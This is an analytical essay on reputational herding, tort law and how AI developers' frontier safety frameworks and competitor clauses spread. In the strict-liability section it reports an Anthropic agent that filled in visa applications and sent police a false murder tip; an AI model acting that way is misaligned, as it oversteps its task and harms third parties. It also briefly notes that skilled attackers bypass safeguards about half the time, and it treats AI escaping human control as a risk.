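The model still helps explain why precautions may be easy to copy. An evaluator who can't tell whether a precaution was necessary has to judge the decision, perhaps by asking whether other firms do the same. This resembles Prat's case in which evaluators see managers' decisions but not the results, and managers conform most readily. A firm could compare results with and without the precaution by ignoring a few warnings at random, but it would have to accept failures that it might have prevented. For a rare disaster, the harm would clearly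 be too great.

Making results more revealing can also have a downside. In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2026), an expert decides whether to approve a project, and a client then decides how hard to work on it. Success requires both a sound project and enough effort, so if the client made little effort, a failure may not be the expert's fault. When effort becomes easier, the client works harder and the expert loses that excuse.

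Suppose the expert has a reputation of 50%, and favourable assessments are right 80% of the time for able experts and 60% for others. A success raises the expert's reputation to 57%, however hard the client worked. A failure lowers it to 46% if effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, and to 41% if effort gives a sound project an 80% chance.

An expert who dislikes risk to future income may therefore approve nothing, even though every project has become more profitable. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that this can happen with some combinations of risk aversion and career concerns, but don't claim that it is usual. Cutting the fixed cost of starting a project has no such effect, because it doesn't change what a failure reveals.

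Lukyanov and Vlasova's work qualifies Prat's case for judging people by results. Prat's manager has to place a bet, which always produces a result, but Lukyanov and Vlasova's expert can avoid being tested by refusing to approve a project. Occasional reports on the expert's other work would eventually reveal the expert's ability, but clients might lose a great deal in the meantime.

### Negligence and trade custom

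When an accident leads to a lawsuit, the court evaluates the defendant's conduct. Under negligence law, the defendant pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm it would cause.

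Courts often look at industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a gale sank two coal barges that two tugs were towing up the US east coast. The tugs had no working radios, which would have let their crews hear the storm warnings and take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

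Custom is still useful evidence for a defendant. If every competent firm takes the same precaution, a better one may be impractical or too expensive, and a judge without technical training has few other ways to tell. American courts have traditionally given custom particular weight in medical cases, and the mock jurors described earlier gave doctors some credit for choosing the standard dose.

A numerical example shows how the choice of legal rule affects copying. Suppose the usual precaution leaves a 2% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm. A better precaution costs $0.5 million more and cuts the chance to 1%. This reduces expected harm by $1 million, so firms should adopt it.

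Now suppose courts rely heavily on custom. After an accident, they find a firm negligent 20% of the time if it took the usual precaution and 50% of the time if it took the unfamiliar one. A safe harbour protects any firm that follows an approved practice, here the usual precaution. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The table gives the firm's expected cost, including the extra $0.5 million for the better precaution.

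| Legal rule | Usual precaution | Better precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, with courts that apply Hand's formula accurately | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Negligence, with courts that rely on custom | $0.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Safe harbour for the usual precaution | $0 | $1.0 million |
| Strict liability | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

Negligence law gives firms the strongest reason to adopt the better precaution when courts know what it costs and how well it works. If courts rely on custom instead, firms keep to the usual precaution, and a safe harbour for approved practices makes them more likely to do so. A safe harbour can still raise standards among firms that do less than the approved practice, and it lets firms know in advance which practices courts will accept. But unless someone keeps the list of approved practices up to date, the whole trade will stop improving.

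Strict liability removes the legal advantage of copying, because the court no longer asks what other firms do. But the firm bears more risk, including the cost of accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. It may respond by buying insurance, raising prices or giving up a useful activity.

Strict liability also fails if the firm can't pay. A firm with only $30 million would lose an average of $0.6 million with the usual precaution and $0.8 million with the better one, including its extra cost, so it would keep the usual one. In this example, strict liability changes the firm's choice only if the firm has more than $50 million to lose.

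A firm that wants the better precaution still has to get its managers to choose it. If a manager loses 4 points of reputation after a shared failure and 37 after a lone one, as in the Scharfstein–Stein table, the expected loss is 0.08 points with the usual precaution and 0.37 with the better one, even though the better one halves the risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. Strict liability changes what the firm wants but not how its board judges the manager. The firm could pass on part of the liability through the manager's pay, but that again exposes the manager to risk.

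### Strict liability for AI companies

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, Kahn (October 2026) reported growing interest in applying strict liability to the most advanced AI systems. Kahn compares it to the law on dangerous animals, under which a tiger's owner is often responsible for anyone it injures, whatever precautions the owner took. Under strict liability, an AI company would gain no legal protection by adopting the same safeguards as its rivals.

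The most basic of the three objections in Kahn's article is that strict liability might not work. One reason is that a company can pay only as much as it has. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly prepared for the aftermath of a cyberattack that cuts off banking, power or water. The damage from such an attack could exceed even a large company's assets, and beyond that point liability gives the company no further reason to be careful.

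The rule could also curtail open-source AI. A developer who lets anyone download a model can't supervise its use or charge each user for the risk, but might have to pay for the harm. Small developers may stop publishing models, or may publish them anyway because they have little to lose.

The third objection is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. If a developer has to pay when a hospital or bank misuses its model, it may prefer to run the service itself so that it can control the risk and keep the profit. This could reduce accidents but leave customers with fewer suppliers.

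Strict liability would also do little about incidents that cause no measurable harm. Kahn describes an Anthropic agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam, so there was almost nothing to compensate. Anthropic told the governments concerned only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its own records. The White House responded by ordering the leading AI companies to report such incidents immediately. Companies that expect to pay for whatever they find may search their records less thoroughly, so a government that combines strict liability with a disclosure rule would need to check what companies report.

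## How safety practices spread among AI developers

A court or a board can compare a firm with its peers only if the industry has a usual practice. Among companies that build the most capable AI models, the usual practice is to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities of the company's models to tests and safeguards. For example, a company might promise to test whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon and, if it could, to add protections before releasing it. No company had published such a policy before September 2023, but twelve had by December 2025.

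### From one policy to twelve

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a framework that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. It required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model passed a certain level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

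OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that both companies had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the original policy, although Google DeepMind's came about eight months after it.

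Days after Google DeepMind's publication, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. The deadline was the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published policy, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one nineteen months after the Seoul summit.

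The order of events is relevant to why the frameworks are similar. OpenAI had not promised governments a framework when it followed Anthropic. Most of the later companies had promised one by a certain date, and they could look at three existing frameworks while writing their own.

### What the policies share

METR compared the twelve policies under nine headings.

| Element | Policies that include it |
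|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
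| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 are the six companies whose policies contain all nine elements. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian developer, contains four. Every company promises safeguards, oversight and updates, which can be promised in very general terms, but fewer describe what would make them stop.

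The companies also use similar vocabulary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all use the term "capability thresholds", while Amazon uses "critical capability thresholds" and Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Several companies also describe similar hypothetical attackers. Anthropic's threshold for weapons concerned people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's concerns anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and G42's concerns someone with only introductory biology experience.

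The companies also mostly worry about the same dangers. In a 2025 report on how its members set thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on three: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or improve themselves without human control. All six members at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) covered at least two.

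### Where they differ

Developers' safety policies can use similar wording for different tests. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta puts a model in its most serious category only if a given attack would not happen without it. If a new model would help novices make a known weapon, but a rival's model already gives the same help, the new model could exceed OpenAI's threshold and still fall below Meta's.

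The policies also vary in scope. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation and models that pursue their own goals, while G42's covers only biological and cyber threats. Cohere's mainly addresses harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, rather than catastrophes. Magic and xAI rely more than most developers on numerical benchmark scores.

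In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five had published a safety framework. The reviewers gave Anthropic's a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had none.

The reviewers found large differences in who has the final say. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for the policy and pays an outside party to check whether the company follows its own procedures. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases, and the reviewers found no defined decision-maker at xAI. Yet METR's table lists all five companies as having some form of oversight,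 so a count of shared elements makes the policies look more alike than they are.

The grades are averages of personal judgements, and each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence. The descriptions of who decides are therefore more informative than the difference between a C+ and a C.

### Three routes to similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field become alike. Governments, or others the organisations depend on, may force them to. Organisations may copy a respected peer because they are uncertain what works. Or their staff may share professional training and networks, and so bring the same ideas of good practice to every employer. DiMaggio and Powell did not expect the three to be easy to tell apart in practice. AI developers have experienced all of them.

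In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it had aimed since the first version of its safety policy to offer an example that others could use for their own. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and wanted such policies to become voluntary standards or the basis for laws. No company had an established way to tell when a model had become dangerous, and that uncertainty gave companies a reason to copy one another.

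In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how competition is supposed to spread responsible practices among AI companies. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

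This is Amodei's own account of Anthropic's strategy, and he names no specific practice or company in the passage. If he is right, rivals adopted some practices to compete for staff. This differs from informational herding because the rivals need not have learned that a practice works, and from reputational herding because nobody needs to be protecting a reputation for ability.

Shared professional networks are easier to document. METR published an early guide to the frameworks in 2023 and has compared them since August 2024, with extracts side by side. Anyone drafting a new policy can use this comparison as an outline. The Frontier Model Forum brings together staff from rival companies and favours more harmonised practices. People also move between these groups. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who co-wrote a critique of the companies' frameworks, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's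 code for AI developers.

### From promise to duty

Laws later began to require safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. In the EU, developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet the AI Act. The code commits them to defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

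GovAI and Anthropic both credit the voluntary frameworks with informing these laws, so companies developed the practice first and lawmakers then imposed it on other developers who might never have chosen it. The laws can't explain the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, but they may explain much of the similarity between frameworks from now on. The Californian law requires a company to describe its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be, so a company could meet that requirement with thresholds modelled on a rival's.

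Anthropic keeps its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite its voluntary policy without changing the document it uses to comply with the law.

### Clauses about competitors

Some of the frameworks also came to share an exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of thirteen organisations refer, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors, which is the risk their model adds beyond what rivals' models already create.

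| Company | Date | What the framework allows or compares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without it |
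| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including freely downloadable models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable ones |

Anthropic's first policy allowed a similar exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic introduced the broader exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own versions within six months. Google DeepMind removed its version in September 2025, but still allows lower security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

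The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, and the careful company may lose customers. OpenAI's clause also has strict conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

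Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish all this. It would have to measure a rival's model even though it struggles to measure its own, and judge safeguards the rival may be keeping secret. It would then have to show that lowering its own safeguards leaves total risk unchanged. For misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together.

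Suppose there are six equally capable models. Five block 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, and the sixth blocks only 80. If every attacker knows this and uses the sixth, 20% of requests succeed, and the other five companies could weaken their safeguards slightly without raising that rate. But if attackers spread their requests evenly across the models, about 4% succeed. If the five companies then lowered their safeguards to block 81 out of 100, each would still be more protective than the sixth, but the success rate would rise to about 19%. Whether OpenAI's conditions permit the change therefore depends on how attackers choose their models, which OpenAI may not know.

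Other dangers don't depend on attackers switching models. A model that gives bad health advice does more harm as more people use it, whatever rival developers do. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second such model roughly doubles the risk that at least one escapes.

Williams and colleagues argue that, even with perfect information, the clauses could erode standards in two ways. Standards could fall suddenly if other companies lower their safeguards to keep up with the least careful one, or slip gradually as each company accepts a small increase in risk. If six companies each made one change that raised total risk by 10%, the total would rise by 77%. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote the clauses, acknowledges the second problem and calls it "risk creep".

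Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also warn that a company that lowers an existing safeguard has already shown it knew about the risk, which could count against it in court. Lowering a safeguard to match a rival may therefore be harder to defend than never having adopted it.

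### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its responsible scaling policy with version 3.0. Earlier versions committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. But as Holden Karnofsky points out in *responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments that rivals didn't share.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. For example, the policy recommends that AI able to take over the work of a large research team be protected by security strong enough to stop thieves backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security. The company also publishes nonbinding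 safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

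Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* attributed the change to competition. It quoted Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, who argues that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". Anthropic gives a similar explanation in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The disagreement is about whether the world is safer when the careful developer carries on.

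In an appendix, Anthropic sets out how it will respond to its competitors. It defines a model as "highly capable" if the model passes the threshold for automating AI research, for example by helping to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
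| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when a delay would hurt the company most. Version 3.1 clarifies that the company may still pause in other situations and would strongly consider it.

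The old clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was careless. Under the new policy, the commitments that apply regardless of rivals are more modest, and Anthropic takes on more commitments if its rivals are careful. The last two rows describe promises to follow other companies, but only towards better safety. These promises depend on good information about those companies, which Anthropic expects it will often lack.

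Anthropic's policy makes it harder to rely on comparisons with rivals when deciding to go ahead. If such a comparison plays a major role, the company has to explain what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then can't approve the decision without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

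### Revisions up to December 2026

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, dated 8 July, guarantees that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports, which previously went to all staff with regular clearance. It also narrows the threshold for automating research. The threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much. According to Anthropic, this version was still current on 2 December.

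According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta also changed their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models used only inside the company, while Meta described threats in more detail and added provisions on loss of control. But the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

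One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Anthropic was the first to introduce a broad competitor clause, but OpenAI had added its own ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The retreat, like the original frameworks, may have spread by imitation, or the companies may have responded separately to the same competition.

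In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. The first two rows of the appendix could therefore begin to apply, depending on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

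Anthropic has also taken steps that its policy did not require. In the autumn, it committed to giving outside evaluators access to its work similar to what an employee has. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies, then called for similar steps across the industry. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

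## Do AI safety leads choose what is defensible?

A safety lead at an AI developer decides or recommends which safety practices the developer adopts. They might choose a test because it detects danger, or because it is defensible, meaning they could easily justify the choice to an evaluator if it turned out badly. Either motive could produce the similar frameworks described above.

No published study seems to measure these motives among safety leads. The closest research covers the wider field of responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and explaining what models do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

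Some studies found that appearances mattered. Organisations sometimes told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of searching for harmful biases. In finance, human resources and healthcare, companies formally required fairness testing to signal their commitment, but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Practitioners in other studies worried that documentation would become a compliance exercise. The law also mattered. European practitioners often knew about the subject from the EU's privacy regulation, and privacy came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities.

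These findings make it plausible that safety leads care about defensibility. But a company can try to avoid a scandal without copying anyone, and testing for bias differs from deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A more direct test would be to ask safety leads what Artinger and colleagues asked German managers, 80% of whom admitted to at least one defensive decision in the past year. If a safety lead admitted to choosing an option they thought was worse, that would rule out the explanation that they copied it because they believed their peers knew better.

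### What each motive predicts

Suppose every leading developer uses the same test to check whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, and a safety lead at another company adopts it. The lead may think the others know something the lead doesn't, or may need the test to win customers and recruits. The law may also require it, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through tort law, which covers compensation for harm. Or the lead may hope to share the blame if the test misses something.

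*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, in which nobody calculates anything. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of its booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, and the managers who approved the last launch sincerely believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are drifting in the same way because, without a mature standard, they treat industry practice as the baseline. They chose *Challenger* and two other disasters because these were well documented, so the cases can show how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly.

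| Motive | Reason the safety lead is likely to give | If a private trial shows that the test doesn't work | Going beyond common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from peers | Other companies' results | Drops the test, unless peers' experience outweighs the trial | Likely for anyone with better information |
| Competition | Customers, recruits or the cost of falling behind | Keeps it for as long as customers or recruits want it | Likely if it attracts customers or recruits |
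| Legal duty | A statute, a code or what a court would expect | Keeps it until the law changes, perhaps with a better test alongside | Unlikely, unless courts reward it |
| Shared blame | Evidence, or "best practice" | Keeps it until the evaluator learns of the trial | Unlikely, except for someone very confident |
| Habit | Nothing has gone wrong so far | Explains the trial away | Unlikely before an accident |

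The reasons safety leads give are the least useful evidence, because a lead who wants protection will also cite research. Their response to a private trial of a safety test is better evidence. If the trial showed that the test was useless, a lead who wants to share the blame would keep the test only while the result was secret, much as B may join a project that only B knows will fail.

Researchers could test this by giving safety leads a hypothetical case in which an internal trial has found a serious gap in a test, then asking whether they would recommend keeping the test. The researchers would vary whether rivals used the test and whether the board would know who made the recommendation. If safety leads were more likely to keep the test when rivals used it, even when the recommendation was anonymous, they would probably be deferring to the rivals' judgement. If rivals' use had this effect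 only when the board would know who made the recommendation, reputation would be the better explanation. But few people do this job, so the sample would be small, and participants might guess the study's purpose.

### How well the evidence supports standard practices

If strong evidence supported the standard practices, we wouldn't need reputation to explain their popularity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept in terms an outsider could check. Nine scored zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The median score for measures against losing control of an AI system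 was 6%.

A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where it would score 75% against a median of 20%. For example, Nvidia promises regular safety drills, and G42 has a formal risk committee, a criterion on which nine of the others scored zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, but that companies could already borrow governance methods from other industries.

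The scores roughly match what we would expect if safety leads wanted only to match their peers, copying the common elements and leaving out the rare ones. We might expect the committees and drills to spread if leads were copying whatever worked best. But committees and drills take time and can limit executives' freedom, so reluctance to adopt them would produce the same pattern. The scores also cover published documents, and a company may have a committee that its framework doesn't mention.

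Managers can also protect themselves without copying peers, by using vague wording. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a legal reason to avoid precise promises.

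The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards was uncertain. Skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past them about half the time. Companies often set their danger thresholds without measured evidence of harm, and they had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which similar behaviour probably had little to do with blame. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The models were similar, so similar test results were to be expected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have looked careless if they hadn't added protections after Anthropic did in May, but they also had evidence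 from their own tests.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that the two main safety tools can't guarantee safety. In alignment training, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. In red teaming, testers try to provoke harmful answers. The raters can be inconsistent, the model may learn the wrong thing from their ratings, and no one can test every possible request. If 10,000 test requests produce no harmful answer, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day might give 30,000 harmful answers. This estimate also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and a determined attacker's do not.

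Spelda and Stritecky conclude that people accept companies' safety claims because of the practices built around these tools rather than what the tools can do. This is close to saying that companies choose what is defensible. But the lack of a guarantee is weak grounds for criticism, since seat belts don't guarantee survival either. A routine that reassures regulators may also find real faults, and Spelda and Stritecky don't show which purpose mattered to the people who adopted it.

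Weak evidence makes it easier for safety leads to copy their peers as protection from blame, because no result clearly shows that the common choice is wrong. It also gives leads who only want to learn a good reason to follow their peers. Suppose half of all safety leads want to learn and half want protection, and that 80% of the learners and 95% of the others would adopt a standard test with little evidence behind it. Then 54% of the leads who adopt the test would want protection, barely more than the original half. If a private trial showed that the test failed, perhaps 10% of the learners and 60% of the others would keep it, and 86% of those who kept it would want protection. Outsiders usually see that a company has adopted a test, but not what it did after a disappointing trial.

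### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy and published an unusually detailed account of the rewrite in February 2026. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. His reasons call for some caution because he was defending his own decision to several kinds of evaluator, but parts of the account don't flatter the company.

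Anthropic's old policy required it to slow down or pause if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds and it didn't have adequate safeguards in place. Its leaders thought models might well cross these thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause or something like it. He describes an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. GovAI also notes that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

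This part of the account supports competition as the explanation. If Anthropic had honestly declared that it had met a threshold, it would have lost its place in the race, however able its safety staff appeared. The closest parallel is Rajan's bankers, who hid bad loans because admitting them was expensive. After the rewrite removed the automatic consequence of meeting a threshold, Anthropic said in its November 2026 filing that it had met the one for automated research. The timing fits Karnofsky's explanation, although by then the threshold had changed and models had become much more capable.

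Karnofsky also describes embarrassment as a useful incentive. The original idea was that a company would work hard to avoid falling short of a standard it had publicly set for itself. He believes this made it harder to trick Anthropic's models into ignoring their safeguards for uses such as making chemical or biological weapons. Strengthening the safeguards required help from many departments with other priorities. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, staff who considered loosening one would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

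Thinking about what they could defend made those employees more careful. They were justifying their decisions by Anthropic's own published standard, so they were concerned about reputation but weren't copying their peers. This concern probably makes people more careful only when the evaluator can understand their explanation. Karnofsky is also unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received, so a goal that was easy to defend may have taken time from better ones.

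Shared blame is a poor explanation for the rewrite itself. Karnofsky expected it to upset people, and he publicly took "significant responsibility" for it. Someone who wanted to share the blame would have waited for another company to go first, or kept the old promises and quietly used the exceptions. He says the main reason was to correct design flaws that had become apparent in practice, which favours learning as the explanation, though from experience rather than from peers. Competition could also explain it, because the new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to keep up with rivals. Anthropic had no peer's example to cite, but GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

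One of Karnofsky's arguments is closer to Keynes's remark about failing conventionally. He expects that Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist if it paused alone in the current political climate. A lone pause could then damage Anthropic's reputation before anyone knew whether the pause was justified. But Karnofsky worries that pausing as a warning would persuade nobody and would help rivals raise money and recruit staff. He doesn't mention the careers of the people who made the decision.

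### How a safety lead's position differs from the model

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers answer to a single evaluator, who eventually learns whether the project was good. AI safety leads answer to several evaluators at once, seldom see the results of their decisions, and work in a small industry.

Leading developers can share blame even though there are few of them, because one peer is enough. But having so few peers makes it harder to judge reliably how much luck contributed to a result. In the earlier example with two kinds of luck, comparison with peers improved the evaluator's judgement only if there were at least seven. A single company can also change what counts as normal, as Anthropic did when it published the first framework.

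The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger problem for the theory, because without a failure there is no blame to share. When nothing has failed, evaluators can judge only the decision, as with the factory's second safety valve. Safety leads might therefore conform a great deal even if evaluators judged failing alone no more harshly than failing with peers.

A choice that satisfies one evaluator may annoy another. An employer may want a model released on time, a regulator may want complete documents, and safety researchers may consider both of them too lax. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A cautious employee trying to impress an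 ordinary employer would be unlikely to write this, but it may earn respect among safety researchers, and Anthropic may tolerate or even value the frankness.

Unlike a fund manager, a safety lead could die from a bad decision. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Suppose a safety lead thinks an unconventional safeguard would lower this risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving their own life, and would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size. If the safeguard also carries a 5% risk of losing a job worth $500,000 to them, the expected loss is $25,000. Fear for their own life would not outweigh their career concerns, but concern for the other eight billion people easily could. Concern for their reputation would give them no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to blame them.

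### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, writing that neither company was acting responsibly. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was not a safety lead. According to Stanciuc, he said that researchers at these companies see the dangers clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.

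Coxon attributed those researchers' behavior to competition and said nothing about who would take the blame. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. The researchers don't think their rivals know better, so this isn't informational herding. Still, the belief that stopping would achieve nothing is also convenient for someone who wants to keep a well-paid job.

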